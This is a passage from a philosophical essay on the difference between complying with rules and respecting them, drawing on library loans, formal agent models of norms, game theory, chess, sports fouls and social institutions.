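But Kant's standard is stricter than what respect for a library's rules requires. He also denies moral worth to helping people because one enjoys making them happy, and the duty he has in mind is moral, whereas Ana can accept the deadline without any moral view of it. In the later *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant allows that the laws of a state, unlike ethics, do not prescribe a motive. A man who pays his debts because he fears the courts has done everything those laws require, so what Kant calls legality is close to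 compliance.

### The system as a player

Cem's calculation treats q as given, but the librarian decides whether to charge him, and he might try to predict her decision from what she wants. Boella and van der Torre build a model on this idea in *Policy Management for Virtual Communities of Agents*, treating the normative system as an agent with its own desires and goals. The subject of a norm chooses before the system reacts, so the subject first works out how the system would react to each option.

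They define an obligation with a sanction entirely in terms of what the subject believes and wants. In the library's case, Cem has an obligation to return his book, with the charge as the sanction and a loan as the condition, if and only if:

1. he believes that, if there is a loan, the library desires the book's return and has it as a goal;
2. he believes that, if there is a loan and he does not return the book, the library desires to count this as a violation and has this as a goal;
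3. he believes that the library desires that there be no violations;
4. he believes that, if the library counts something as a violation, it desires to charge him and has this as a goal;
5. he believes that the library desires not to charge anybody;
6. he desires not to pay the charge.

The third and fifth clauses give the library a reason not to find violations or impose charges indiscriminately. The sixth is the only clause about what Cem wants, and it concerns only the charge. A borrower too rich to mind the charge would have no obligation with this sanction, but she might still have the simpler kind of obligation, which Boella and van der Torre define by the first three clauses alone. Neither definition requires the subject to want to do what the norm demands, so an agent can have an obligation in either sense without accepting it.

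One of their examples concerns an agent that complies purely out of fear. It has two desires, to avoid making a certain effort and to avoid the sanction, and the second outranks the first. If the effort is a trip to the library, the agent compares two outcomes:

| Choice | Predicted reaction | Agent's unfulfilled desires | System's unfulfilled desires |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes the trip | none | to avoid the trip | none |
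| stays at home | finds a violation and imposes the charge | to avoid the charge | the book's return, no violations, no charges |

The system would rather not impose the charge, but responding to violations matters more to it, so the threat is credible. The agent knows this and makes the trip, because it wants to avoid the charge more than it wants to avoid the trip. The model ranks desires without giving them numbers, and the agent has no doubt about how the system will react, so nothing in the model corresponds to the 0.6. The example is equivalent to Cem's calculation with q equal to 1.

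If the librarian is shy, the fourth clause fails. The library still wants the book back and counts lateness as a violation, so the simpler kind of obligation remains. But the agent stays at home, because doing so now leaves none of its desires unfulfilled.

Boella and van der Torre contrast the selfish agent, which tries to achieve its own goals first, with a "respectful" one, which always tries to fulfil the goals of the normative system. The respectful agent would make the trip no matter what the librarian was like. The two agents can have the same beliefs about the library, including predictions, and differ only in how they rank their own goals against the library's. The respectful agent's ranking is a plausible formal counterpart of acceptance.

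In the model, one authority can also supervise another. In one example, a community obliges the owner of a computer to let members download a file, but the owner has its own rule against downloads. The owner normally allows the download to avoid being counted as a violator by the community. If it believes that the member is a hacker who will damage its system, it refuses and accepts the community's reaction. The community has no authority above it to fear, so it must enforce its rules because of its own goals. A chain of agents who each obey for fear of the next must therefore end with one who enforces the rules for some other reason.

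### Types of agent and the order of rules

The idea that an agent's character lies in how it settles conflicts comes from an earlier design for software agents called BOID, after its four components: beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001, *The BOID architecture*). Each component is a set of conditional rules. The agent merges their outputs into a set of goals, which it can then hand over to an ordinary planning program (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022, *BOID*). The outputs may conflict, and *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) sorts agents into types by how they resolve these conflicts.

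In the simplest version, the agent ranks all its rules. Starting from the facts, it finds the highest-ranked rule that applies and would add something new without causing a contradiction. It adds that rule's conclusion, then searches again from the top of the ranking. A realistic agent ranks its beliefs above everything else. Among realistic agents, a social one ranks obligations above desires, and a selfish one does the reverse.

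Suppose that a borrower has a loan, no relevant intentions, and four rules:

- belief: if I am to avoid the charge, I must return the book on time;
- obligation: if I have a loan, I return the book on time;
- first desire: I avoid the charge;
- second desire: if I have a loan, I keep the book past the deadline.

If the borrower is social, the belief rule does not apply at first, because avoiding the charge is not yet a goal. The obligation rule adds the goal of returning the book. The first desire adds the goal of avoiding the charge, and the second desire adds no goal because it contradicts the obligation.

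If the borrower is selfish, the first desire applies before the obligation and adds the goal of avoiding the charge. The agent then goes back to the top, where the belief rule now applies and adds the goal of returning the book. The agent again drops the second desire, and the obligation rule adds nothing when the agent reaches it. Broersen and colleagues included such feedback loops so that an agent would consider all the effects of its actions before committing to them.

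Both borrowers end up with the same two goals. If they learn that the library has stopped collecting charges, they no longer have the belief rule. The social borrower still returns the book because of the obligation rule. The selfish borrower adopts both desires and does not apply the obligation rule, because it would contradict the second desire.

Governatori and Rotolo's BIO agents have beliefs, intentions and obligations but no separate desires. They reason in defeasible logic, and the type of agent determines which kinds of rule can defeat which. An obligation defeats a contrary intention in a social agent, while in a deviant agent the intention defeats the obligation. Another type keeps both, so it concludes that it has an obligation to return the book and also intends not to. This type is the best model of Cem when the librarian is shy, because he knows what the rule requires. In the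 selfish BOID agent, the obligation never enters the final set of goals, and one has to look at the agent's rules to see that it knew about the obligation.

An agent that is social in either sense comes much closer to respect than a selfish one, since it would make the same decisions without the sanction. But a strict order is crude. Unless another obligation intervened, the social BOID agent would follow the most trivial rule even against its strongest desire, such as the desire to see a dying friend, which people who respect rules would not usually do.

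### Removing considerations from the balance

An alternative to a strict order is to give the rule a weight. Suppose the library's requirement that a borrower return a thriller today counts 4 in favour of returning it, the pleasure of finishing it counts 3 against, and the rain counts 2 against. The borrower keeps the book, because 5 is more than 4. But if she always decided like this, it would be strange to say that she took the deadline as binding, because she would be treating it as one more consideration, like the rain.

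Joseph Raz argued instead in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) that a rule requiring an act is both a reason to do it and an "exclusionary reason", which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. The deadline excludes the thriller and the rain, so the borrower has 4 in favour of returning the book and nothing against. This would be true even if the thriller counted 30. But exclusionary reasons have a limited scope. The library's deadline presumably does not exclude medical emergencies, so when Ana's neighbour collapsed on day 14, she could weigh his life against the deadline.

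A formal model could represent a regulative rule as a triple (x, y, E), where E lists the kinds of reason that the rule excludes. If x is in the agent's belief set, y becomes an obligation as before, and the agent discards every reason against y of a kind listed in E, then adds up the rest. In the BOID architecture, this would mean deleting some of the desire rules instead of placing them all after the obligations. The two approaches can give different results when obligations tie. Suppose a rescuer can save only one of two identical twins and remembers that the first owes him money. If he merely ranks desires below obligations, his desire for the money can break the tie. If the duty to rescue excludes private gain, the debt is no longer a reason against saving the second twin, and he has to choose in some other way.

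Cem fails Raz's test even when he returns the book, because he lets the value of five more days with it count against the rule and would have kept it if that value had been high enough. A person fails the test if she would act on an excluded reason, but she can think of one and still pass. Ana may notice that she could probably keep the book without paying, and even work out the probability, as long as she does not decide on that basis.

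Critics of Raz find it irrational to disregard admittedly good reasons, and some think that a rule only changes the weights of reasons. Raz replies that people often do better by following a rule than by judging each case on its merits, especially when they are tired, tempted or badly informed. That is a good defence of rules with exclusionary force, but respecting a rule need not always involve excluding reasons. A borrower who gives the deadline a weight of 100 will ignore thrillers and rain as reliably as one who excludes them, though she would break the rule for a good enough offer. It seems too strict to deny that she respects the rule. Exclusion is better regarded as one way of accepting an obligation, perhaps the usual way for small ones.

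### When following depends on other people

Cristina Bicchieri argues in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) that people who follow social norms mostly do so conditionally. A person prefers to follow a norm if she expects enough others to follow it, and also believes that enough others expect her to follow it and may be prepared to punish her if she doesn't. Without these expectations, she may not want to follow it at all.

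For example, a reader may keep quiet in the library as long as other readers do, and start to chat once everyone else is chatting. The rule of silence is still in force, so by the earlier definition she no longer respects it. If conditional preferences are as common as Bicchieri thinks, very few people would count as respecting any social norm under a definition that required unconditional conformity.

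We can soften this result in two ways. First, the condition may be part of the norm. Perhaps the custom in that library is only that people keep quiet while others are trying to read, so the obligation lapses when everybody talks. Second, if the written rule contains no such exception, we can still say that she respects it, but only in situations where others do their part. This limit is more creditable than Cem's, because a reader who refuses to be the only quiet person in the room may be thinking about fairness, whereas Cem would be glad to be the only borrower whom nobody charges.

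Bicchieri's account also leaves room for different motives. Other people's expectations may move someone because she fears their disapproval, because she wants to please them, or because she thinks that what they expect of her is reasonable. Only the third clearly involves acceptance. (Whether rules can persist as equilibria, with each person following them because the others do, is a separate question about institutions.)

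### Standards in force

Woods (2018) argues in *The Authority of Formality* that a group's standards can give its members reasons even if the standards have no deeper justification. He compares etiquette with "schmetiquette", an invented code for the same behaviour with slightly different verdicts. People can break the rules of either code, but only etiquette matters to anybody. For Woods, a standard is in force for a group when its members are disposed to treat violators as liable to sanction and to regard this liability as serious and worth avoiding. The sanction may be as mild as pointing out that someone has been rude.

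The standard applies to members of such a group even if they don't care about it. Cem cannot answer the librarian by saying that he never cared about the deadline. By contrast, if an onlooker objects to an illegal chess move, the players can answer him fully by explaining that they are playing checkers with chess pieces.

Being liable to a sanction is different from deserving one. Someone who innocently wanders over a do-not-cross line may be liable to prosecution, though nobody ought to prosecute him. Liability is also different from actually receiving a sanction. Woods points out that a person may be rude, and so liable to criticism, even if everyone thinks she is being polite. This second distinction matters for Cem, who wants to avoid the charge but does not mind being liable to it. A borrower who did mind might count being liable as a loss of m. Being late would make her liable whether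 or not the librarian noticed, so she would comply when m + 5q is greater than 3. If m is 4, she returns the book on time even when q is 0.

Woods holds that when a standard is in force, the group has "respect-based" reasons to obey it, which are fully explained by the fact that the standard is in force. If reasons come from desires, for example, the group has a reason to obey because it wants to avoid liability. A member also has such a reason if she stands in the right relation to the standard. Cem may have no respect-based reason to return his book if his reasons come from his own desires, since he does not share the group's wish to avoid liability, but if reasons come from what is valuable, his membership might be enough to give him one.

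Even if Cem has this reason, he does not act on it. Woods is asking what reasons people have, while a definition of respect concerns the considerations that move them. His argument does help with the worry that respect for a mere library rule is a kind of superstition. Some philosophers object to people who care about doing the right thing as such, rather than about what makes it right. Woods replies that his account does not require this attitude, and that the attitude is sometimes good to have. After spending time in what he calls bureaucratic anarchy, he became convinced that a fetish for correct procedure can benefit a community.

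A person can mind being liable under a rule without accepting the rule. An anxious visitor might think the library's deadline has no claim on her, yet hate to be in the wrong by anybody's standards. Her decisions would follow the rule, but she would be managing her anxiety, much as Cem manages his money.

### Mixed motives

Most borrowers probably think they ought to return their books and would also rather not pay. To see whether these mixed motives are compatible with respect, let m now stand for the weight a borrower gives to the obligation itself. Suppose that q is 0.4, so a late borrower pays 2 on average, and that being late is worth 3 to her, as it is to Cem. She complies if m + 2 is greater than 3.

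| Weight of the obligation (m) | With the charge | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | keeps the book | keeps the book |
| 2 | returns it | keeps the book |
| 4 | returns it | returns it |

The borrower with a weight of 4 respects the deadline even though she also dislikes the charge, because the obligation alone would have been enough to make her return the book. This fits Raz's account, on which a rule excludes reasons for breaking it but not other reasons for following it. Philosophers who discuss Kant have considered a similar test, on which an act can have moral worth despite the agent's other motives if the motive of duty would have been enough.

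The borrower with a weight of 2 is harder to judge. Neither the obligation nor the charge alone would have been enough to make her conform. Unlike Cem, she counts the obligation as her own, but she stops conforming when the charge is removed. She respects the rule over the range of situations in which the library enforces it, but not over a wider range that includes a broken till, so "weak respect" seems a fair description.

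Whether an agent passes the test of sufficiency depends on the size of the temptation. If nobody charged her, the borrower with a weight of 4 would give up a gain of 3, but she would keep a gripping thriller that offered a gain of 6. One could measure the strength of her respect by the largest gain she would give up without any sanction, though there is no such maximum for somebody who excludes gains of that kind altogether. The measure also assumes that the charge does not change m, which experiments on sanctions give some reason to doubt.

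Self-interest can also be an agent's reason for adopting a rule in the first place. Suppose Cem gets tired of calculating probabilities and decides that his life would go better if he treated due dates as binding. A year later the librarian stops charging fines, but Cem still returns his books because they are due. Neither Kant's admiration nor Castelfranchi's conditions would extend to this case. But Hart counted long-term self-interest among the possible reasons for accepting a rule, and the definition of respect also allows it, because Cem now decides by the rule even though he adopted it for gain. If he checked the librarian's habits each time before deciding whether to keep to his policy, he would still be calculating his chances of being fined.

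## What do players, cheats and spoilsports show about respecting the rules of a game?

Cem ended up treating due dates as binding because his life went better that way. Similarly, when people start a game, they accept restrictions they could easily do without, because without the restrictions there would be no game. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined game-playing in terms of this acceptance. He also described three kinds of people who join a game without quite playing it, and they are good test cases for the definition of respect.

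### Accepting unnecessary obstacles

In *The Elements of Sport*, Suits (1973) notes that a long-distance runner could truthfully say that his goal is to take part in a race, to win it, or to cross the finish line ahead of the others. A runner who cuts across the infield may cross the line first without winning. Suits calls crossing the line first the pre-lusory goal (from *ludus*, the Latin for "game"), because one can describe it without mentioning any game. To win, a runner has to reach this goal by means that the rules permit.

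The rules of a game never permit the easiest means of reaching its goal. Shooting a boxer in the head would keep him down for a count of ten, but the rules of boxing exclude it. Suits calls such rules "constitutive" because, together with the pre-lusory goal, they determine which game it is. In the terms used so far, most of them are regulative, since they prohibit things that people could do anyway. Calling them the game's defining rules is therefore less confusing.

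Outside games, it would usually be irrational to welcome a rule whose only effect was to make things harder. Suits imagines Smith, who is travelling from A to C to hear a concert and learns that a rule forbids him to go through B. B is safe and lies on the quickest route, so Smith wants the rule revoked. Jones is also going from A to C, but he wants to keep the rule because he is racing Robinson to C without going through B. Jones has what Suits calls the lusory attitude, which means that he knowingly accepts the defining rules just so that the activity they make possible can take place. To play a game is to try, with this attitude, to bring about a certain state of affairs using only permitted means, where the rules exclude more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones.

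The lusory attitude therefore means accepting the rules for a particular reason, whereas a player can respect them for any reason. A girl who plays chess only to please her grandmother may treat every rule as binding on her without caring whether chess exists, so she can respect the rules without having the lusory attitude.

Someone who pursues a goal while following a moral rule is not necessarily playing a game either. Suits (1967), in *What Is a Game?*, imagines that he can save a sleeping colleague only by shooting the colleague's would-be murderer. Because he is committed to a rule against killing, he tries to grab the murderer's weapon instead, and gets there too late. Like Jones, he was trying to reach a goal without breaking a rule, but nobody would call this a game, because his reason for accepting the rule was not to make a more difficult kind of rescue possible.

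Respect for a game's rules is not always to a player's credit. Another of Suits's characters, a racing driver, sees a child on the track. He can avoid the child only by leaving the track, which would disqualify him, so he drives on and runs the child over. Suits argues that this man is still playing a game, and more whole-heartedly than an ordinary driver would. The driver presumably also meets the four conditions for respect. A driver who swerved would knowingly break a rule, as Ana did when she took her neighbour to hospital.

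### Four people at a chessboard

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits classified people by whether they acknowledge a game's rules and whether they acknowledge its goal. Filip Kobiela sets out the classification in Argumenta's *The Background of Constitutive Rules* (2018). A player acknowledges both. A trifler makes only legal moves but does not try to reach the goal. A cheat tries to reach the goal by breaking the rules, and a spoilsport acknowledges neither. The following table adds the four conditions of respect to this classification.

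| | Acknowledges rules | Acknowledges goal | Recognition | Acceptance | Conformity on beliefs | Dependence | Respects the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Trifler | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cheat | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Spoilsport | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

Suits calls acknowledging a rule "recognising" it, but the cheat does recognise the rules in the sense defined earlier, and he usually knows them very well. He lacks acceptance, at least of the rules he breaks. The cheat's row describes only the situations in which he breaks them.

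The trifler is the most useful of the four for understanding respect. Suppose she moves her pawns to make a symmetrical pattern and ignores the loss of her queen. Her compliance is not vacuous like Eli's, because she could have made an illegal move on any turn. If the rules had given pawns a different move, she would have used that move to build her pattern. She will lose quickly, but she respects the rules of chess as fully as a grandmaster does. Some triflers have a serious purpose. In *How to Understand Rule-Constituted Kinds*, García-Carpintero counts as a trifler a trainer who lets a trainee win to motivate him.

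Kobiela argues that the trifler does not break a rule of the game by not playing to win, although playing to win might be a rule of some higher level. The laws of FIDE, the international chess federation, state that each player's objective is to attack the opponent's king so that the opponent has no legal move. But this objective is not an obligation, and a player who forgets it has not made an illegal move. Organisers can add a rule that obliges players to pursue the goal. At the 2012 Olympics, badminton officials disqualified four pairs who had tried to lose, under a rule that required players to use their best efforts. A trifler would break that rule. Without such a rule, respecting the rules and pursuing the goal are separate matters.

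The cheat is the opposite case and shows the same separation, though his goal may not be to win the game. Suits points out that someone who cheats at poker to get the pot has changed his goal from winning a game to gaining money. He can still achieve the pre-lusory goal, as the runner on the infield can.

The cheat and the spoilsport have the same entries under all four conditions, but they behave differently. In *Homo Ludens*, the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga claimed that the spoilsport is the bigger problem for the other players. *On Being a Poor Sport*, from the University of Tulsa, suggests this is because the cheat still respects the rules enough to hide what he is doing. This is a very weak kind of respect, the same kind that a burglar shows for the criminal law by wearing gloves.

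Suits gives a better explanation of the difference. The rules of chess both describe positions and prescribe conduct, and the cheat relies on the descriptions while ignoring some of the prescriptions. He might move a knight illegally because he expects everyone to agree that the resulting position is checkmate. Suits's spoilsport does not accept even the descriptions. When his opponent tells him that his king is immobilised, he picks it up and waves it about to prove that it can move. The cheat therefore accepts the constitutive rules, which settle what counts as what, but rejects some regulative ones, while the spoilsport rejects both kinds. The condition of acceptance does not capture this difference because it covers only obligations. One could add a condition for institutional facts, but neither man would respect the rules either way.

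### The touched bishop

Under the touch-move rule in chess, a player who touches a piece may have to move it. The rule is a convenient example because it combines a constitutive and a regulative rule, and because a player breaks it by making a move that would otherwise be legal.

Suppose it is White's turn in a tournament game. She deliberately takes hold of her bishop, and then notices that any bishop move will lose her queen, whereas a knight move would win her opponent's. Let t mean that she has touched the bishop and that the contact was not clearly accidental, and let a mean that she first announced that she was only adjusting it. Let i mean that she touched it with the intention of moving it, c that the bishop has a legal move, and m that she moves the bishop. If one leaves out the provisions for castling and for touching several pieces, FIDE's *Article 4* contains these two rules:

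C = {(t ∧ ¬a, i)}

R = {(i ∧ c, m)}

White believes t and ¬a, and the rules about how bishops move supply c. The constitutive rule adds i, and the regulative rule then detaches m, so she has to move the bishop, which loses her queen.

The intention i is an institutional fact. White may have taken hold of the bishop only because she liked the feel of the wood, but under the article any contact counts as intentional unless it is clearly accidental or the player has already announced an adjustment, traditionally by saying "j'adoube". She could have made any legal move if she had said this first or if the bishop had been unable to move. Online chess has no touch-move rule, so a player can pick up a bishop on the screen, put it back and move another piece.

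Three people in White's position might do the following:

- A respectful player moves the bishop. She would much rather move the knight, and in an online game she would have put the bishop back.
- A cheat checks whether her opponent was looking, says "I adjust" a little late, and moves the knight. She knows that the touch counts as intent and that she has to move the bishop, but she does not treat this obligation as her own.
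- A novice has never heard of the rule and moves the knight because it is the better move. Beginners often touch several pieces before they decide, according to chess.com's guide, *Touch Move Rule*.

The cheat and the novice make the same move, and neither of them complies or conforms on her beliefs. The novice's ignorance of the rule is no excuse under conformity on beliefs, just as ignorance was no excuse for the Dora who thought the library allowed sixteen days. The novice also fails the condition of recognition, which the cheat meets. If an arbiter explains the rule and the novice puts the knight back, she may respect the rule from then on. If the bishop move had been the best one, all three players would have made it and complied.

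A fourth White believes that she said "I adjust", but she only thought the words. Her belief set contains a but not ¬a, so it does not contain i, and as far as she knows, she may move the knight. Like Dora with her misread stamp, she can respect the rule while breaking it.

A chess player who touches one piece and then moves the knight instead may get away with it. The opponent loses the right to claim a touch-move violation once he touches a piece with the intention of moving or capturing it. So if Black replies without noticing White's violation, the knight stays where it is, even though White broke the rule.

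### Is the cheat still playing chess?

In *What Is a Game?*, Suits argues that a cheat cannot really win a game, because winning requires playing it and playing requires obeying its rules. On this view, someone who breaks a defining rule is not really playing. Philosophers of sport regard this as the strictest version of formalism, on which a game is simply what its rules define.

The argument fits some cases well. A golfer who lies about his score may receive the trophy, but it seems wrong to say that he won the competition. García-Carpintero also collects some unwelcome consequences of the argument. Gaylord Perry, a pitcher in the baseball Hall of Fame, is generally thought to have thrown illegal "spitballs", pitches made after putting a substance on the ball, throughout his career. If the argument is sound, he was not playing baseball in those games, and neither were his teammates. Chess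 also presents problems for the formalist, although people often cite it as a game that allows no violations. United States rules state that if an illegal move comes to light only after each player has made ten more moves, it stands and the game continues. In the FIDE laws that García-Carpintero quotes, a player who breaks the rules three times loses the game, which implies that the player was playing a game despite the violations.

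Formalists have tried several replies. One is that a cheat has agreed to take part in one activity and deliberately engages in another. But García-Carpintero sees no reason to think that Perry wanted to do anything other than pitch in a baseball game. Another reply is that a move is illegal only if the referee rules that it is. If so, people who play without a referee never break a rule, and referees never overlook a violation. A third reply limits the formalist thesis to a hard core of rules that nobody can break without ending the game, such as football's rule against using one's hands. But the match continued after Diego Maradona scored with his hand at the 1986 World Cup.

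García-Carpintero does not give up the idea that rules define games. He argues that formalists have misread the definitions. The rule about castling, a joint move of king and rook, can be read in two ways:

- descriptively: a move is castling only if the king is not in check;
- normatively: a move is castling only if players are not allowed to make it when the king is in check.

A player who tries to castle out of check has not castled at all on the descriptive reading, but has castled illegally on the normative reading. Timothy Williamson, who proposed a similar account of the rules for making assertions, remarked that it would be pointless to forbid an impossible combination of acts.

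The normative reading is better for a theory of compliance. If breaking a rule took a player out of the game, all players would comply by definition, much as borrowers of e-books do. Suits may still be right that a cheat does not deserve the title of winner, but we can accept that and still say he was playing.

### Rules as designed and rules in force

What players do may also differ from the rulebook. Fred D'Agostino objected in 1981 that formalism ignores what he called the ethos of a game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) describes this as the unofficial, implicit conventions that determine how players and officials apply the rules in practice. Basketball referees, for example, allow a good deal of contact that the written rules prohibit.

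Even decisions that seem mechanical may depend on such conventions. Tallarita (2026), in *Calling Balls and Strikes*, argues that a baseball umpire calling a pitch relies on shared practices and unwritten principles as well as written rules. A formalist can accept much of this. *Formalism Conventionalized* defends Suits's definition by adding David Lewis's account of conventions, which people follow to coordinate with one another. On this view, conventions pick out and adapt the rules, but the rules still define the game.

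García-Carpintero accommodates the ethos by using John Rawls's distinction between a practice as designed and a practice in force. Anyone can write rules for a variant of chess in which bishops jump over pawns. Those rules describe a possible game, but they oblige nobody until some group accepts them. García-Carpintero adds that, even when the rules are in force, a particular afternoon at the board is an instance of the game only if the participants are committed to being answerable to them.

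For compliance and respect, N should be the system in force. Two friends who always let each other put pieces back are not breaking the touch-move rule, because it isn't in force in their games. If one of them insisted on it after the other had touched a bishop, he would be misunderstanding the rules of their game. But the ethos should not excuse everything. If several players in a tournament secretly retract their moves, they share a habit, but they hide it because they know the rule is still in force.

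The commitment to being answerable also explains the spoilsport. In an example from Ishani Maitra, a batter called Derek refuses to leave after three strikes because he thinks a fourth would entertain the spectators. If he is stubborn enough, he has stopped playing baseball. García-Carpintero argues that a rational person cannot behave like this while intending to be answerable to the rules. A cheat can have that intention, because even though he hides his violation, he may accept that he should forfeit the game if caught.

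García-Carpintero goes further and says that a cheat's motives are compatible with being committed to obeying the rules. This is hard to believe of a player who plans her late "I adjust" in advance. Being answerable to a rule is a weaker condition than respecting it, and cheats meet only the weaker one. Being answerable to the rules is enough for playing a game, so one can play a game without respecting all its rules.

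### Fouls that players commit on purpose

In the last minute of extra time in a 2010 World Cup quarter-final, the Uruguayan striker Luis Suárez stopped a certain goal for Ghana with his hands. The referee sent him off and awarded a penalty kick, which Ghana missed, and Uruguay won the match. If three penalty kicks in four succeed, handling the ball gives a team one chance in four of staying level when it would otherwise be sure to lose. Having a player sent off hardly hurts the team when the match is nearly over.

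Black (2026), in *When a Foul is Not a Foul*, defines strategic fouls as deliberate violations by players who expect a sanction and treat it as a disadvantage to be weighed. Black distinguishes them from cheating, and the intentions certainly differ, since a cheat hopes the referee won't see the violation, while a player who commits a strategic foul knows the referee is watching.

Whether the defender respects the rules depends on whether the penalty is a sanction for a violation or a condition of a permitted option, like the fee in a library that lets borrowers pay to return books late. If the rules allow players to handle the ball and take the penalty, the defender has complied with them.

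Suits comes close to the view that such penalties are prices. He thinks that a rule with a fixed penalty differs from other defining rules because a player who breaks it is still playing the game, and not necessarily badly. In hockey, for example, incurring the penalty is sometimes tactically correct. But a tactically correct violation is still a violation. Fixing the consequences of a foul does not permit it, just as the defence in Governatori's privacy act did not supply a missing permission.

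An unwelcome consequence does not by itself make an act a violation either. *Let ’em Play* gives the example of a pitch that the umpire calls a "ball". This is bad for the pitcher, but nobody would say he has committed an infraction and received a penalty. Hart made the same point about law. If someone makes a will without the necessary witnesses, the will is invalid, but he has not committed an offence.

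The legal philosopher George Letsas thinks tactical fouls are more like offences. In a passage that *Intentional fouling in sports* (2021) quotes, he compares them to theft, which the law does not treat as an option to be weighed by its advantages and disadvantages. He also describes the early English football club Corinthian, whose players never fouled intentionally. When the referee awarded a penalty kick against them, their goalkeeper stepped aside and did not try to save it. The Corinthians evidently did not think a team may choose to foul as long as it accepts the penalty.

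The way the penalties are graded gives Letsas some support. Football's laws punish deliberate handball more severely than accidental handball, even if both keep the ball out of the goal. If the penalty were only a price, it would be strange for it to depend on whether the handball was deliberate, since a shop does not charge more for something bought on purpose.

The answer probably varies by sport. *Conventional Fouls* argues that a strategic foul is justifiable if a legitimate convention in that sport allows it. Basketball players widely accept fouls that stop the clock, and may see fouling and taking the penalty as a legitimate option. Football players generally condemn handling the ball to prevent a late goal. D'Agostino classed accepted fouls as impermissible but acceptable, which critics have found implausible. It is simpler to say that the written prohibition is no longer fully in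 force. If neither opponents nor officials criticise a basketball player for fouling to stop the clock, and they would all do the same in her place, the system in force probably lets her either avoid fouling or foul and concede free throws. She conforms to that system, and if she would stop fouling once the league seriously prohibited it, she also respects its rules.

The defender who handles the ball, by contrast, knows that the rule in force forbids this. By his own beliefs he is not conforming, so in that situation he does not respect the rule. If he leaves the pitch without protest, he may still respect the rule about sending off, just as a borrower may deliberately keep a book too long and then pay the charge willingly.

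If Suits is right about what winning is, the defender cannot justify handling the ball by citing a more important obligation to his team. On Suits's account, his obligation to help the team win is an obligation to help it win by permitted means, so it already includes the rule against handling the ball and cannot outweigh it. Ana's more important obligation, to her neighbour, was different because it came from outside the library's rules and would have existed without them.

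Players disagree about some fouls, such as tripping an opponent to stop a counterattack in football. Some think the player has simply made a sensible decision and accepted a yellow card as the result, while others think the player has done something wrong. As long as no convention settles the matter, it may be indeterminate which rule is in force, and therefore whether a player who commits such a foul respects the rules of football.

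## Must the members of an institution respect its rules, or is compliance enough?

People who dislike the rules of football can stop playing, but few can escape the property and traffic laws where they live. Institutions such as property and money therefore have to work among people who never agreed to their rules, including some who resent them. If these people comply anyway, it is not obvious that the institution needs anything more from them. According to one influential theory, an institution needs only that each member has an incentive, of any kind, to follow its rules when the others do.

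### The dry river

In *A Unified Social Ontology*, Guala and Hindriks (2014) explain the theory with a story about two peoples, whom they call the Nuer and the Dinka. The Nuer graze their cattle north of a river and the Dinka graze theirs south of it. Then the river dries up, and cattle can easily cross. For any piece of land, a Nuer herder and a Dinka herder must now each decide whether to graze it. If both do, they fight, which is worth 0 to each. Staying away is worth 1, and grazing without a rival is worth 2.

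| | Dinka grazes | Dinka stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Nuer grazes | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Nuer stays away | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

(The Nuer's payoff comes first.) In game theory, an equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. This game has two obvious equilibria, in which one herder grazes and the other stays away, but the table gives no basis for choosing which herder grazes. If each herder privately tossed a coin, the four outcomes would be equally likely and each would get 1 on average, the same as they would get by always staying away.

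In the story, the two peoples simply carry on as before. The Nuer graze land north of the old riverbed, and the Dinka graze land south of it. Suppose that half of the disputed land lies on each side, and that the Dinka keep to this rule. A Nuer herder then has four strategies:

| Nuer's strategy | Northern land | Southern land | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| follow the rule | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| always graze | 2 | 0 | 1 |
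| never graze | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| graze only in the south | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The same figures hold for a Dinka herder, with north and south swapped. No herder gains by deviating alone, either on average or on any particular piece of land, so the border needs no guards, and herders need no sense of duty to keep to it. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium because both players base their choices on the same outside signal, here the position of the land. A public coin toss for each piece of land would work equally well.

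Hindriks and Guala (2014), in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, define institutions as rules in equilibrium. They argue that a rule has no effect on its own. A French law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers was still formally in place in 2010, but nobody had tried to enforce it for a long time. On American highways with a limit of 65 miles an hour, many people drive at up to 75 and the police have good reason to ignore them, so the limit that drivers and police actually follow is closer to 75.

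Equilibrium is not enough either, because some animals reach it. When a male speckled wood butterfly enters a patch of sunlight that another male occupies, the two skirmish briefly and the intruder nearly always leaves. This pattern has the same structure as the grazing rule, but Hindriks and Guala deny that butterflies have property, because a butterfly can play only this one strategy, whereas people can represent a rule in words or other symbols and adopt a different rule. Members of an institution must therefore be able to represent its rules, which is close to the condition of recognition. *A Unified Social Ontology* is less demanding, since it allows that a convention could survive by imitation alone. If so, a valley full of people like Ben, who returns his library books by habit, could maintain the border.

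A Nuer herder who cares only about her cattle recognises the rule and conforms to it. If the two peoples had adopted the opposite arrangement, she would have grazed in the south. She would even have followed a rule that gave the whole valley to the Dinka, since staying away is better than fighting. But if the rule had kept everybody off some strip of land, she would have grazed there alone and gained 1. She is in the same position as Cem, whose decisions depended on the library's rules only as long as this benefited him. She doesn't accept the rule, but the border still works perfectly well.

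### When breaking the rule pays

Many institutions have to stop people from doing something they would gain from. Suppose two families share a well that silts up. If both clean it, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one family cleans it, that family gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each family does better by not cleaning, whatever the other does, and no signal like the riverbed can change that.

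Guala and Hindriks deal with such cases by adding a cost, δ, for violating a norm. A family that neglects the well while the other cleans it then gets 3 − δ. When δ is at least 1, neither family gains by leaving the work to the other, so it becomes an equilibrium for both to clean the well. It remains an equilibrium for both to neglect it, since a family that cleans alone gets only 0. The norm therefore makes cooperation stable once both families cooperate, but it doesn't guarantee that either will start.

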